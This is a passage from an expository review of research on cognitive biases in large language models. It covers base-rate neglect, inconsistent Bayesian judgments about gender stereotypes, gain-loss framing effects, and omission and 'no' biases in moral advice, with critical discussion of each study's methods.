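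High scores on genuine puzzles don't show whether newer models have overcome the problem. In *Puzzling-Bench* (November 2026), GPT-6.1 Sol solved 74.8% of 255 puzzles written by people, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 66.1%. GPT-6.1 Sol did best on wordplay, riddles and rhymes, with 84% to 86%. But in the experiment by Fascendini and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate of the nine models on genuine riddles and the least accurate on altered ones.

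## Judging probabilities by Bayes' rule or by resemblance

The golden sheep problem supplies every number needed to solve it, so an answer is either right or wrong. Most judgments of probability can't be checked this way. For example, nobody can say exactly how likely a man described as quiet and fond of puzzles is to be an engineer. But psychologists can still test whether an answer takes account of how many engineers there are.

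The proportion of engineers is a base rate, meaning how common something is in a population before any evidence about the individual case. Bayes' rule is the formula for combining a base rate with evidence. For a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$, its odds form is

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds on the hypothesis after taking the evidence into account. On the right, the prior odds come from the base rate, and the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

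*Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Li and Rui, 2024) includes a typical problem among its test questions. In a city where 15% of people are at least 185 cm tall, a witness who judges height correctly 80% of the time says that an attacker was that tall. The prior odds are 15 to 85 and the likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4, so the posterior odds are 60 to 85, which gives a 41% probability that the attacker was that tall. Someone who forgets the 15% base rate will say 80%.

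Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people tend to neglect base rates when a description fits a stereotype. As *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) recounts, they showed people descriptions of individuals supposedly picked at random from 100 engineers and lawyers. Some people were told the group had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others were told it had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. A given description has the same likelihood ratio in both cases, so the posterior odds should differ by a factor of (70/30)/(30/70), or 5.44. Instead, people judged by how closely the description resembled their idea of an engineer or a lawyer, with little or no regard for how many of each were in the group.

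Psychologists call judging probability by resemblance the representativeness heuristic. Resemblance is relevant because it bears on the likelihood ratio, but it can't replace the whole Bayes' rule calculation.

### A test that needs no right answer

In July 2024, Li and Rui gave six models a version of this experiment about a professor called Jason. They told the models that psychologists had written descriptions of 100 successful professors, and that Jason's had been chosen from these at random. In one prompt, 75 of the professors worked in computer science and 25 in the humanities. The other prompt reversed the numbers. The models had to give the probability that Jason was a computer scientist.

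If the description has a likelihood ratio of $D$, the posterior odds should be $3D$ when the base rate is 75% and $D/3$ when it is 25%. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{3D}{D/3} = 9$$

The description cancels out of the ratio, so Li and Rui did not have to decide how strongly it pointed to computer science. A ratio of 9 means the answers fully reflected the base rate, and a ratio of 1 means the base rate had no effect on them.

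One description presented Jason as 30, married, able, motivated and well liked, with no hint of his field. GPT-4o gave probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, an odds ratio of 9. When the description instead had Jason enjoying coding and mathematical puzzles, GPT-4o gave 0.78 and 0.74, an odds ratio of about 1.25. The table shows the odds ratios for all six models and the averages for people that Li and Rui compiled from Kahneman and Tversky's 1973 study and later replications.

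| | No stereotype | Computer science stereotype | Humanities stereotype | Ratio under Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 | 1.25 | 1.04 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | 9 | 1.18 | 1.02 | 9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8.86 | 1.68 | 1.29 | 9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 9 | 1.52 | 1.6 | 9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.36 | 2.58 | 1.28 | 9 |
| Mistral Large | 3 | 1.62 | 1 | 9 |
| People | 2.25 | 2.02 | 1.99 | 5.44 |

GPT-4o's answers about the puzzle-loving Jason contradict each other. With a base rate of 75%, it gave a probability of 0.78, which implies that the description has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 and so is almost no evidence about his field. With a base rate of 25%, it gave a probability of 0.74, which implies a ratio of about 8.5 for the same description.

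The models and the people had different base rates, so their ratios are not directly comparable. One way around this is to suppose that an answer uses the prior odds raised to a power $w$, where $w = 1$ is Bayes' rule and $w = 0$ ignores the base rate. Then

$$w = \frac{\ln(\text{observed ratio})}{\ln(\text{ratio under Bayes' rule})}$$

For GPT-4o, $w$ is 1 without a stereotype and 0.1 or less with one. For people it is about 0.5 without a stereotype and 0.4 with one. So people on average gave the base rate roughly half its proper weight whatever the description, while GPT-4o went from full weight to almost none. Li and Rui compare the models' two patterns to System 1 and System 2, but the human averages show hardly any switch between patterns. (An average could hide one, if some people used the base rate fully and others ignored it.)

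The perfect score without a stereotype also doesn't show that the model can combine a base rate with evidence. If the prompt says that 75% of the professors are computer scientists and the description is uninformative, 0.75 is the right answer, and the model can produce it by repeating the number it was given.

### How one word restored the base rate

Small changes that Li and Rui made to the wording provide better evidence. When they asked GPT-4o to "compute" its probability instead of "indicate" it, its answers about the puzzle-loving Jason went from 0.78 and 0.74 to 0.95 and 0.67, a ratio of about 10. Asking for the "posterior probability" instead of the "probability" gave a ratio of 8.8, and asking for the "posterior" gave 9.5. With the humanities stereotype, the three changes produced ratios between 8.5 and 11.7.

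GPT-4o's answers, which it could not have copied from the prompt, imply a likelihood ratio for the description of 6.3 under one base rate and 6.1 under the other. The model therefore gave the description nearly the same weight both times and combined it with the base rate.

Li and Rui report that the new wording made GPT-4o work through Bayes' rule step by step. The word "posterior" may therefore matter less than the text it led the model to write, much as a sentence about algebra helped davinci-003 with the bat-and-ball problem. "Posterior" is also a term from statistics, so it indicates the type of problem. Both explanations fit the idea that context selects how a model answers, but neither requires a mechanism that weighs a Bayesian answer against an intuitive one. Li and Rui tried these changes only on GPT-4o.

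When a question supplied every number, strong models calculated the answer without such prompting. The five best models answered the question about the tall attacker correctly 96% of the time on average, compared with 11% for the weakest group and less than 35% for people. Most of the strong models did as well when the same numbers were about the attacker's race or sex instead of height, although Gemini 1.5 Pro gave no usable answer about race.

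These high scores may be partly due to familiarity with the problem, which psychologists usually tell as a story about taxis, with the same percentages and the same answer of 41%. The best models averaged only 39% on a less familiar version, in which a second witness, who is right 70% of the time, says that the attacker was shorter. But that score is unreliable because the published answer key again gives 41%. The correct answer by Bayes' rule is 23%, since the second witness's statement multiplies the odds by 30/70, so Li and Rui may have marked correct answers as wrong.

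### When the model has to recall the base rate

In August 2024, Li and Rui tested five models on a harder problem that supplied no numbers. They described Adam, an American graduate student who is curious about plants, loves animals, enjoys solving puzzles and is good with abstract concepts. The models estimated how likely he was to be studying agricultural and veterinary science, computer science or business. In separate conversations, the models also estimated how common each field was and how much Adam resembled a typical student in it.

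The table shows GPT-4o's average estimates when the question listed all three fields together.

| Field | Base rate | Probability for Adam | Resemblance (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agricultural and veterinary science | 4% | 62% | 0.90 |
| Computer science | 13% | 24% | 0.58 |
| Business | 20% | 9% | 0.26 |

The probabilities rise with resemblance and fall as the base rates rise. This could be correct, since strong evidence can outweigh a low base rate, but the description would need a likelihood ratio of about 39 to raise the probability from 4% to 62%. When Li and Rui asked GPT-4o directly how probable the description was for a student in that field and for one outside it, it answered 0.75 and 0.74, a ratio of about 1.01.

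Li and Rui go too far in concluding that the description was uninformative and that the models should have stayed close to the base rates. A love of plants and animals surely makes agricultural or veterinary science somewhat more likely. The models' direct estimates are poor evidence about the description, because they too rose and fell with resemblance. GPT-4o was clearly inconsistent, but the experiment can't show how far 62% was from a reasonable answer.

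Stronger instructions mostly failed here. Li and Rui first asked GPT-4o for the "posterior conditional probability", then told it to "compute" that probability, and then told it to use Bayes' rule. The estimate for agricultural and veterinary science, originally 62%, was 65%, 68% and 59% under the three instructions. GPT-4o referred to Bayes' rule but still based its estimates on resemblance. The word "compute" had been enough in the Jason problem, probably because that prompt included a base rate to use in the calculation.

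Only the last instruction, which told GPT-4o to estimate each quantity first and then combine them, made it calculate step by step. The answer fell to 39%, but the calculation used the wrong base rate. GPT-4o took the field's share of students to be anything from 10% to 30%, though it had estimated 2% to 4% when asked separately. With a likelihood ratio of 2.6, for example, a base rate of 20% gives a probability of 39%, while a base rate of 4% gives about 10%.

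Li and Rui call this difficulty recalling base rates. But GPT-4o gave much lower figures when the question didn't mention Adam, so the description of Adam may have distorted its recall. If so, resemblance biased the base rate, which should have corrected for it. Telling a model to use Bayes' rule can't prevent that, but supplying the base rate can. Li and Rui conjecture that training on human preferences encouraged the models to rely on resemblance.

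The Jason results may not hold for newer models, since all the models tested date from 2024 or earlier. Reasoning models write out their steps without being asked, so if written steps explain the effect of "compute", these models should give a ratio near 9 even when the prompt says "indicate". The Adam problem would be a harder test for them, because GPT-4o's calculation failed there when it recalled the wrong numbers. Even when newer models have all the numbers, they don't always apply Bayes' rule correctly, as the golden sheep problem showed.

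### Who is the doctor?

Using a base rate can also seem unfair. In *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*, Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018) asked people to imagine a man and a woman who work at the same hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. People estimated the chance that each was the doctor, then learned that either the man or the woman had performed surgery, and estimated again. They also estimated the percentage of doctors who perform surgery and the percentage of nurses who do.

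About two thirds of American doctors are men, and nurses do perform some surgery, such as removing skin cancers. Suppose someone starts out thinking that there is a 70% chance the man is the doctor, and that doctors are three times as likely as nurses to perform surgery. By Bayes' rule, if the man performed surgery, there is an 88% chance that he is the doctor, but if the woman did, there is only a 56% chance that she is.

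People's answers were close to those that Bayes' rule gave from their own estimates. On average, they put the chance of being the doctor at 86% for the man, where Bayes' rule gave 88%, and at 78% for the woman, where it gave 72%. Resemblance also predicts a higher figure for the man, since he fits the stereotype of a doctor better, but it doesn't predict how much higher. Cao and colleagues therefore take the close match as a sign that people combined base rates with the evidence. People may have done better here than with the engineers and lawyers because they used base rates they already believed and considered each part of the problem separately.

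Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, put the same questions to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 420 times each. On average, GPT-4o gave the man a 96% chance and the woman 95%, while Claude gave the man 98% and the woman 99%. These answers are numerically close to optimal, as Vitali and Banaji say.

But the task hardly tested whether the models used base rates. GPT-4o said in 99% of conversations that no nurses perform surgery, and Claude said so in all of them, compared with 35% of people. If only doctors perform surgery, the likelihood ratio is infinite, and whoever performed it must be the doctor, whatever the base rate. Cao and colleagues had also told some people that the man or woman performed CPR, which both doctors and nurses do. That version would have required the models to use the base rate, but Vitali and Banaji tested only surgery.

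The order of the questions strongly affected the models' answers. Before Claude learned who performed surgery, its median estimate of the probability that the man was the doctor was 71% if it had already answered the question about how many doctors and nurses perform surgery, and 50% if it had not. By the standard of consistent reasoning, this shift is a bias, because how often nurses operate has no bearing on whether this man is a nurse. But the same order made Claude's later answers more coherent. Once it had stated that nurses never perform surgery, it put the chance that the surgeon was the doctor at 100% in all 210 conversations. When the question about how many doctors and nurses perform surgery came last, the median was 95%.

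People also showed order effects in the hospital scenario, but smaller ones than the models did. In a matching scenario about a pilot and a flight attendant, order had no detectable effect on people, but it moved GPT-4o's median estimate of the probability that the man was the pilot from 80% to 95%.

### Judging someone who gives the same answer

Cao and colleagues also told people that a man and a woman had both performed surgery and asked who was more likely to be a doctor. This time 93% said the two were equally likely. People then read that a "Person X" had said the man was more likely to be a doctor, and rated how fair, just, accurate and intelligent that statement was. The average rating was 2.3 on scales from 1 to 7. In another experiment, people could share 30 cents with Person X. They gave 4 cents on average if Person X had chosen the man, and 10 cents if Person X had called the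 two equally likely.

To test whether the same people did both things, Cao and colleagues had 348 participants make their own estimates about the pilot and then rate Person X's statement about the doctor. The evidence in the pilot scenario was that the man or the woman had spoken to air traffic control. Vitali and Banaji repeated this with the two models, keeping both parts in one conversation. The table shows the average results.

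| | Chance the man is the pilot, if he spoke to air traffic control | Chance the woman is the pilot, if she did | Rating of Person X (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90% | 68% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 92% | 2.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | 95% | 1.0 |

Both models also rated the man and woman who had performed surgery as equally likely to be doctors in all 840 conversations. Vitali and Banaji conclude that the models are hypocritical in the way people are, but more so, because they condemn someone for the same reasoning the models had just used.

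Cao and colleagues suggest how people's two judgments could be consistent. A sexist and a statistician could both say that the man is more likely to be a doctor, but people may assume that a stranger who says so is more likely to be a sexist. They could then be using base rates for both the probability question, which is about hospitals, and the rating, which is about Person X's character. This would explain why they rated the statement unfair. It doesn't easily explain why they rated it inaccurate, when most of them believed that some nurses perform surgery and that the man was more likely to be the doctor to begin with. Their moral judgment therefore seems to have affected their factual one. Making their own estimates first may have reduced this effect, since the average rating was a point higher in the combined experiment than in the original one.

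It is harder to call the models inconsistent, at least in the case of the doctor. GPT-4o and Claude nearly always answered that nurses never perform surgery. If that were true, the man and the woman would be equally likely to be doctors, and Person X would be wrong. The answer about nurses was mistaken, but rating Person X's statement inaccurate followed from it.

The models' answers about the pilot were also not a good example of the reasoning they condemned. GPT-4o almost always said that flight attendants never speak to air traffic control, so Bayes' rule gave about 100% for both the man and the woman. It still gave the woman 6 points less, which by its own estimates was an error toward the stereotype. Claude's estimates justified a gap of about 2 points, but it reported a gap of 4.

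The models' ratings are harder to defend for other jobs. When Person X said that a man who had carved up a pig, put out a fire or poured concrete was more likely than a woman to do that for a living, people's ratings were close to neutral, but the models rated the statement harshly for all three jobs. Plenty of people who carve a pig are not butchers, so the base rate should matter here and Person X was probably right. Vitali and Banaji didn't ask the models for their own estimates for these jobs, so the study doesn't show a direct contradiction between the models' estimates and their ratings. But the pattern suggests that the models rate almost any such comparison of men and women harshly, whatever the statistics.

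Claude acted on the objection more than GPT-4o did. In an imaginary version of the money game, Claude gave Person X nothing for favouring the man and 15 cents for calling the two equally likely. GPT-4o gave about 14 and 15 cents respectively, even though it rated the first statement far lower.

GPT-4o had also let an attacker's sex affect a probability when Li and Rui's question supplied the percentages. It therefore seems to answer differently when asked to calculate than when asked to judge someone's remark, but the two questions also differed in subject matter. A fairer test of hypocrisy would ask a model to estimate the probability for both a man and a woman, using evidence weak enough for the base rate to matter, and then ask it to rate another person who gave the same estimates.

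## Choices that change with the wording of gains, losses and actions

A framing effect occurs when people choose differently because the same outcomes are described in different words. The best-known example is a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, in which a disease threatens 600 people and participants choose between two programmes. One group reads that the first programme will save 200 people for certain, while the second has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. A second group reads that 400 people will die under the first programme, while the second has a one-in-three chance that nobody will die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 will.

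If 200 of the 600 survive, 400 die, so the first programme has the same result in both versions, and so does the second. The gamble also saves 200 people on average. Either choice is reasonable, since people may reasonably seek or avoid risk, but they should make the same choice in both versions. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the original experiment, 72% chose the certain programme when they read about lives saved and 22% when they read about deaths.

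Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is prospect theory. It holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life saved or lost matters less to them than the one before. As a simplified illustration, suppose that the value of a gain is the square root of its size, and that a loss has the same value with a minus sign. Then

$$\sqrt{200} \approx 14.1 \; > \; \tfrac{1}{3}\sqrt{600} \approx 8.2, \qquad -\sqrt{400} = -20 \; < \; -\tfrac{2}{3}\sqrt{600} \approx -16.3$$

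The certain programme looks better when people count lives saved, and the gamble looks better when they count deaths.

People may not take the two versions to mean the same thing. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, recounts David Mandel's finding that the effect largely disappears once researchers account for how people interpret the numbers. Someone may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". The certain programme is then better in the first version than in the second, so choosing differently is not a mistake.

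### Letting models read more before they choose

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, built four scenarios with the same choice. The scenarios put at risk 600 people in an outbreak, $600,000 in a reserve fund, 600 units of equipment in a storm, and 600 hectares of forest in a wildfire. The safe option keeps a third for certain, and the risky one keeps everything or nothing. Each scenario has a gain version and a loss version.

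Before choosing, a model could read up to two, three or four of seven information cards with titles such as "Cost" and "Worst case", or none. It then answered with a single letter and no written reasoning. The table shows how much less often, in percentage points, each model chose the safe option under loss wording than under gain wording.

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
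|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Without cards, all six models showed the human pattern, with gaps of 27 to 79 points. Every model's gap was smaller with two cards, but with more cards the models diverged. GPT-4.1's gap almost closed, while GPT-4o-mini's grew larger than it had been with no cards.

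Chandramouli and Gernand warn that the drop at two cards may not mean that information made the models less sensitive to wording. The prompt format also changed. Without cards, a model answered immediately, whereas with cards it first selected which ones to see and then chose an option in a second turn. The cards also mostly counted against the gamble. In the outbreak scenario, for example, they revealed that the risky programme would take about two weeks to work and might have unknown side effects.

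This matters because the models already chose the safe option 83% to 100% of the time under gain wording. An argument against the gamble could therefore mainly change the answers under loss wording, which would shrink the gap. GPT-4.1's results fit this account. With two cards, its safe choices rose from 38% to 89% under loss wording and stayed at 100% under gain wording. But GPT-4o-mini's gap grew between two and four cards, and neither the format nor the slant of the cards explains this, since both stayed much the same.

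When Chandramouli and Gernand paraphrased the original scenarios without changing the numbers or the frame, the gap with no cards still varied by 7 to 50 points between versions, depending on the model. One wording of one scenario is therefore a poor guide to how strongly framing affects a model.

They also gave the scenarios to 198 students at Penn State, who could open up to four cards. When students opened at most one card, they chose the safe option 69% of the time under gain wording and 49% under loss wording. They chose it 4 percentage points less often under gain wording after opening two or three cards, and 6 points more often after opening four, but neither difference was clearly distinguishable from zero.

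The study can't show that reading more protected the students from the effect of wording. They chose how many cards to open, so those who opened several may have been more careful to begin with. Each student also saw only one version of each scenario, and the two gain scenarios always came first. By the time students reached the loss scenarios, they were opening fewer cards, perhaps because they were tired. Across all 792 decisions, students chose the safe option 67% of the time under gain wording and 56% under loss wording, according to the published counts. This 11-point gap doesn't depend on who chose to open more cards, but the effect of wording still can't be separated from the effects of topic and order.

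### The famous text and an edited version

The structure and numbers of all four scenarios come from the disease problem, which appears in many textbooks. The models may therefore have learned how people answer this problem, rather than a general tendency to gamble when facing losses.

Imperatrice and colleagues tested this possibility with Jev, the model that assigns probabilities to listed options without writing any reasoning. They gave it the original problem and an edited scenario, each 500 times in gain wording and 500 times in loss wording. Judged only by its choices, Jev was barely biased. In the original problem, it chose the certain option every time under gain wording and 97% of the time under loss wording. In the edited scenario, it chose the certain option every time under both wordings.

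The probabilities changed much more. In the original problem, loss wording raised the probability Jev gave to the gamble by about 34 points, from roughly 5% to 40%, the same direction as in people. In the edited scenario, loss wording lowered it by about 11 points, from roughly 31% to 21%. Jev's reported confidence implies these percentages. The certain option remained more probable in every version, so neither change showed up in the final choices.

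If Jev had a general tendency to take risks with losses, the effect might have been weaker in the edited scenario, but it should not have reversed. The result is easier to explain if Jev had learned the human pattern along with the famous text. Still, there was only one edited scenario, and something else in its content could have caused the reversal.

The same study found an even sharper contrast on another classic problem, where the task is to judge whether a person is more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and belong to an activist group. The second can't be more likely, because everyone it describes also fits the first. Jev chose correctly all 500 times on the original problem and wrongly all 500 times on an edited one. Familiarity produced the logical answer here, but it seems to have produced the human bias in the disease problem. This may be because Jev learned from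 published discussions, which explain the right answer to the job problem but mostly report how people choose in the disease problem.

Chandramouli and Gernand's results are partly consistent with this. Once GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could read cards, nearly all of their remaining gap came from the outbreak described in terms of deaths, the scenario closest to the original. But that version also mentions death outright, whereas the gain version leaves out what happens to the other 400 people. Without cards, every model also had a gap of at least 23 points in the comparison where all the losses were of equipment or forest. Familiarity with the disease text alone can't easily explain that gap, though the models may have recognised the numbers.

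### Described scenarios and bare mathematics

Payne wrote new scenarios with three options instead of two. The safe option gives half a point for certain, the middle one gives a 50% chance of one point, and the risky one gives a 25% chance of two points. All three are worth half a point on average. The points might be market share, career advancement, the score in a match or control of territory. GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking mode and Claude Sonnet 4 without it each answered every version 25 times. The table shows the percentage of times the five chose the safe option.

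| Scenario | Gain wording | Loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| Championship match | 88.8 | 8.0 |
| Border dispute | 67.5 | 25.2 |
| Border dispute, in French | 40.0 | 24.8 |
| Maritime crisis | 54.6 | 24.2 |
| Business merger | 62.4 | 65.6 |
| Trade route | 82.1 | 88.0 |
| Career change | 41.6 | 87.2 |

In the sporting and military scenarios, the models took more risks when the choice was worded as a loss rather than a gain, as prospect theory predicts. They did the opposite in the career scenario, and the wording made little difference in the other two.

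When Payne removed the stories and gave GPT-4o and o3 the same choices in mathematical notation, the framing effect disappeared. o3 reported indifference between the options in all 200 trials, and GPT-4o did so in 196 of 200. When Payne made them pick one, every valid answer was the certain option, under both frames. Payne concludes that the models can reason consistently about abstract risk, and that the bias comes from the language of the scenarios. Li and Rui also found that wording affected GPT-4o's probability judgements, which changed when they asked it to "compute" a probability.

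The apparent reversal of prospect theory may just reflect sensible responses to different facts, because the stories did not keep the facts constant. In the gain version of the championship match, the score is tied with two minutes left, so even a small lead could win the title. In the loss version, the team trails by 15 points. Preventing half a point is useless there, so a coach who abandons caution is responding to the score. GPT-4o gave this reason for choosing the all-out attack. Similarly, the loss version of the career scenario describes widespread layoffs in a declining industry, which is a good reason to take a guaranteed job elsewhere.

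The mathematical version may also have changed the goal. In the solutions that Payne prints, o3 uses a linear value function, under which twice the gain is worth twice as much, so three options with the same average are equally good. If the problem supplied this function, as o3's wording suggests, indifference was the correct answer. The trials in which the models had to choose are more informative, because the function does not determine how to break a tie, and the models broke it the same way under both frames.

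Payne found no systematic difference between the reasoning models and the others. But Chandramouli and Gernand cite a comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues in which gain and loss wording affected conversational models but not reasoning models. Payne's versions differed in their facts, so a model that reasoned well might choose differently in each.

### Doing nothing and saying "no"

Answers to moral questions can depend on whether an option requires someone to act. People tend to judge harm they cause by acting more severely than equal harm they allow by doing nothing, a tendency psychologists call omission bias.

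*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 people from a representative American sample. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the experiments. The first experiment used 13 moral dilemmas, on subjects such as assisted suicide and whistleblowing, and nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. In the dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule.

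They also had a separate bias towards answering "no". Suppose someone asks "Should I report my colleague?" and, in another conversation, "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?" An adviser who prefers inaction will answer "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second. An adviser who prefers the word "no" will answer "no" to both, recommending silence in the first conversation and reporting in the second.

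A second experiment, with 474 new participants, reworded the dilemmas into logically equivalent versions. The models again showed both biases, while people's answers stayed relatively stable. The third experiment used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The models showed both biases strongly, and people showed neither. People therefore have a weaker preference for inaction than the models in some dilemmas, but only the models seem to prefer answering "no".

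*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models also tend to answer "no" outside moral dilemmas, whether "no" means agreeing or disagreeing. People, by contrast, tend to agree with whatever a survey asks, a habit called acquiescence bias. In English, replacing neutral A and B options with "yes" and "no" increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

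The models' preference for inaction had limits. In Cheung and colleagues' group problems, they were more willing than people to give money away or help a competitor. Models also act readily in the trolley problem, where pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from five people to one. Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report in *Pull or Not to Pull?* that every model they tested pulled the lever, as did 73% of people who voted online. When the other track held four people, every model still pulled the lever, compared with 68% of voters. The models may have learned the usual answer to the trolley problem, or they may act when doing so clearly saves more people.

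Training for conversation is a likely source of both biases. Cheung and colleagues found them in the chat version of Llama 3.1, but not in the version trained only to predict text or in one that other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. They made this comparison in only one family of models.

### Separating inaction from its outcome

Refusing to act may simply reflect a preference for the outcome of inaction. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to rule this out with OMIT, a set of 218 moral scenarios that each come in two versions. In one scenario, a driver has hit a deer, which is suffering, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend waits for instructions, and the question is whether to have the friend kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether to stop the friend.

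Someone who thinks the deer should die will answer "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second, and someone who thinks it should live will do the reverse. Answering "no" to both lets the deer live in the first version and die in the second. Lee and colleagues count two "no" answers as omission bias and two "yes" answers as action bias. The table shows the percentage of scenarios with each result for eight of the 13 models.

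| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0 | 0.9 | 44.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0 | 2.3 | 52.8 |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2 | 2.3 | 72.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9 | 0.5 | 81.7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 73.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 | 4.6 | 84.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3 | 22.7 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4o | 6.0 | 8.7 | 85.3 |

The first two columns together show whether a model's inconsistent answers favor "yes" or "no". A model that was merely unsure would sometimes answer "no" twice and sometimes "yes" twice. GPT-4o did both about equally often, so its inconsistent answers show little bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost as consistent as GPT-4o, but nearly all its inconsistent answers were pairs of "no". Gemini 2.0 Flash's were more often pairs of "yes".

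OMIT separates a preference for inaction from a preference for an outcome, but not from a preference for the word "no", because "no" means leaving things as they are in both versions. A model that had no view about acting but always said "no" would get the highest possible score for omission bias. Cheung and colleagues' results give reason to take this problem seriously. Lee and colleagues could distinguish the two preferences by adding questions in which "yes" means inaction, such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?"

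The rates also overstate how often the bias would appear in moral questions generally, because Lee and colleagues selected scenarios on which GPT-4.1-mini gave conflicting answers when it played five kinds of moral philosopher. The eight models in their main test answered "no" twice in 30% of these scenarios, compared with 17% of scenarios drawn at random from the whole collection. No people took the test, so it can't show whether the models are more biased than people.

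Its best evidence about context comes from changing the instructions. Asking the eight models to think step by step reduced pairs of "no" from 30% to 14% and raised consistent answers from 64% to 72%. Pairs of "yes" also rose, from 6% to 14%, so part of the bias changed direction instead of disappearing. Asking for a general moral principle first had a similar effect on average, but it raised Llama 3.1 8B's pairs of "no" from 49% to 90%.

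Two other prompts asked for a tentative answer before any further thought. One then had the model argue for the opposite answer, and the other had it imagine the scenario with the default reversed. Pairs of "no" answers rose to 40% and 57%, even though both prompts seem well designed to expose an inconsistency. Lee and colleagues suggest that once a model has chosen inaction, its later reasoning tends to justify that choice. De Neys describes people using deliberation in the same way.

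### When a change of wording should matter

Some changes to a question can't give anyone a reason to answer differently. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgements shifted when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" were replaced with "(A)" and "(B)". Such a shift is clearly an error, and so is answering "no" to two opposite questions about the same act, because the answers contradict each other.

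A preference for inaction is harder to condemn. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* recounts that people think directly causing harm is worse than passively allowing it. Many would defend that view after careful thought. Someone could refuse both to order the deer's death and to prevent it because they think the decision belongs to the friend. That position is consistent, even though the two refusals lead to different outcomes for the deer.

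The default can also be evidence. Lee and colleagues give the example of an adviser who would let a scheduled operation go ahead but would not arrange the same operation if nobody had scheduled it. In real life, an operation is usually scheduled because a doctor has recommended it. The adviser is inconsistent only if the patient's condition, risks and benefits are known to be the same in both cases, as Lee and colleagues stipulate.

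Gain and loss wording can carry information in the same way, since people who say that a plan "saves 200" are often recommending it. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that such shortcuts succeed in many circumstances, and suggests judging a bias by how well it works in the real world. That standard is reasonable for a model that has to interpret incomplete messages, but it does less to justify a model changing its choice when the prompt states every outcome.

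Researchers could tell these cases apart by stating both numbers in both versions, so that one reads "200 will live and 400 will die" and the other reverses the order. If the gap closed, the models had probably been filling in missing facts. Chandramouli and Gernand ran something close to this test on GPT-4o-mini. Their "Benefits" card describes what each option would save, and their "Worst case" card describes what it would fail to save. With up to four cards available, GPT-4o-mini opened both in at least four fifths of its runs, and its gap was still 66 points.

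## Whether longer thinking removes bias

If a chain of thought functions as System 2, a model that thinks longer should be less biased. Hagendorff and colleagues argued early on that written reasoning on problems like the bat and ball serves as a System 2 process as well as resembling one. Later results partly support this view. Writing out the reasoning removed nearly all of Qwen3-14B's belief bias on syllogisms. The sentence about algebra made davinci-003 give fewer intuitive answers, but most of its answers were still wrong. These experiments compare some reasoning with none, so they don't test whether longer reasoning reduces bias more. Testing that requires varying only how long a model thinks.

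### Six biases and four thinking budgets

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, ran this test in October 2026 with 30 short scenarios about management decisions, five for each of six biases. Each scenario had a control version and a second version with a feature that should not affect the choice. To test anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate, the second version mentioned such a number. The models chose from 7 or 11 numbered options. Kraishan gave each model each version ten times at every setting, for a total of 12,350 requests.

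The seven models came from four families, and each reasoning model had a non-reasoning counterpart. Claude Haiku 4.5 counts as two models, one with thinking and one without. GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off served as its own counterpart. Thinking can't be switched off in DeepSeek R1 or the thinking version of Qwen3, so Kraishan compared them with DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-Instruct.

The bias score for a scenario is

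$$s = k \cdot \frac{\mu_T - \mu_C}{n - 1}$$

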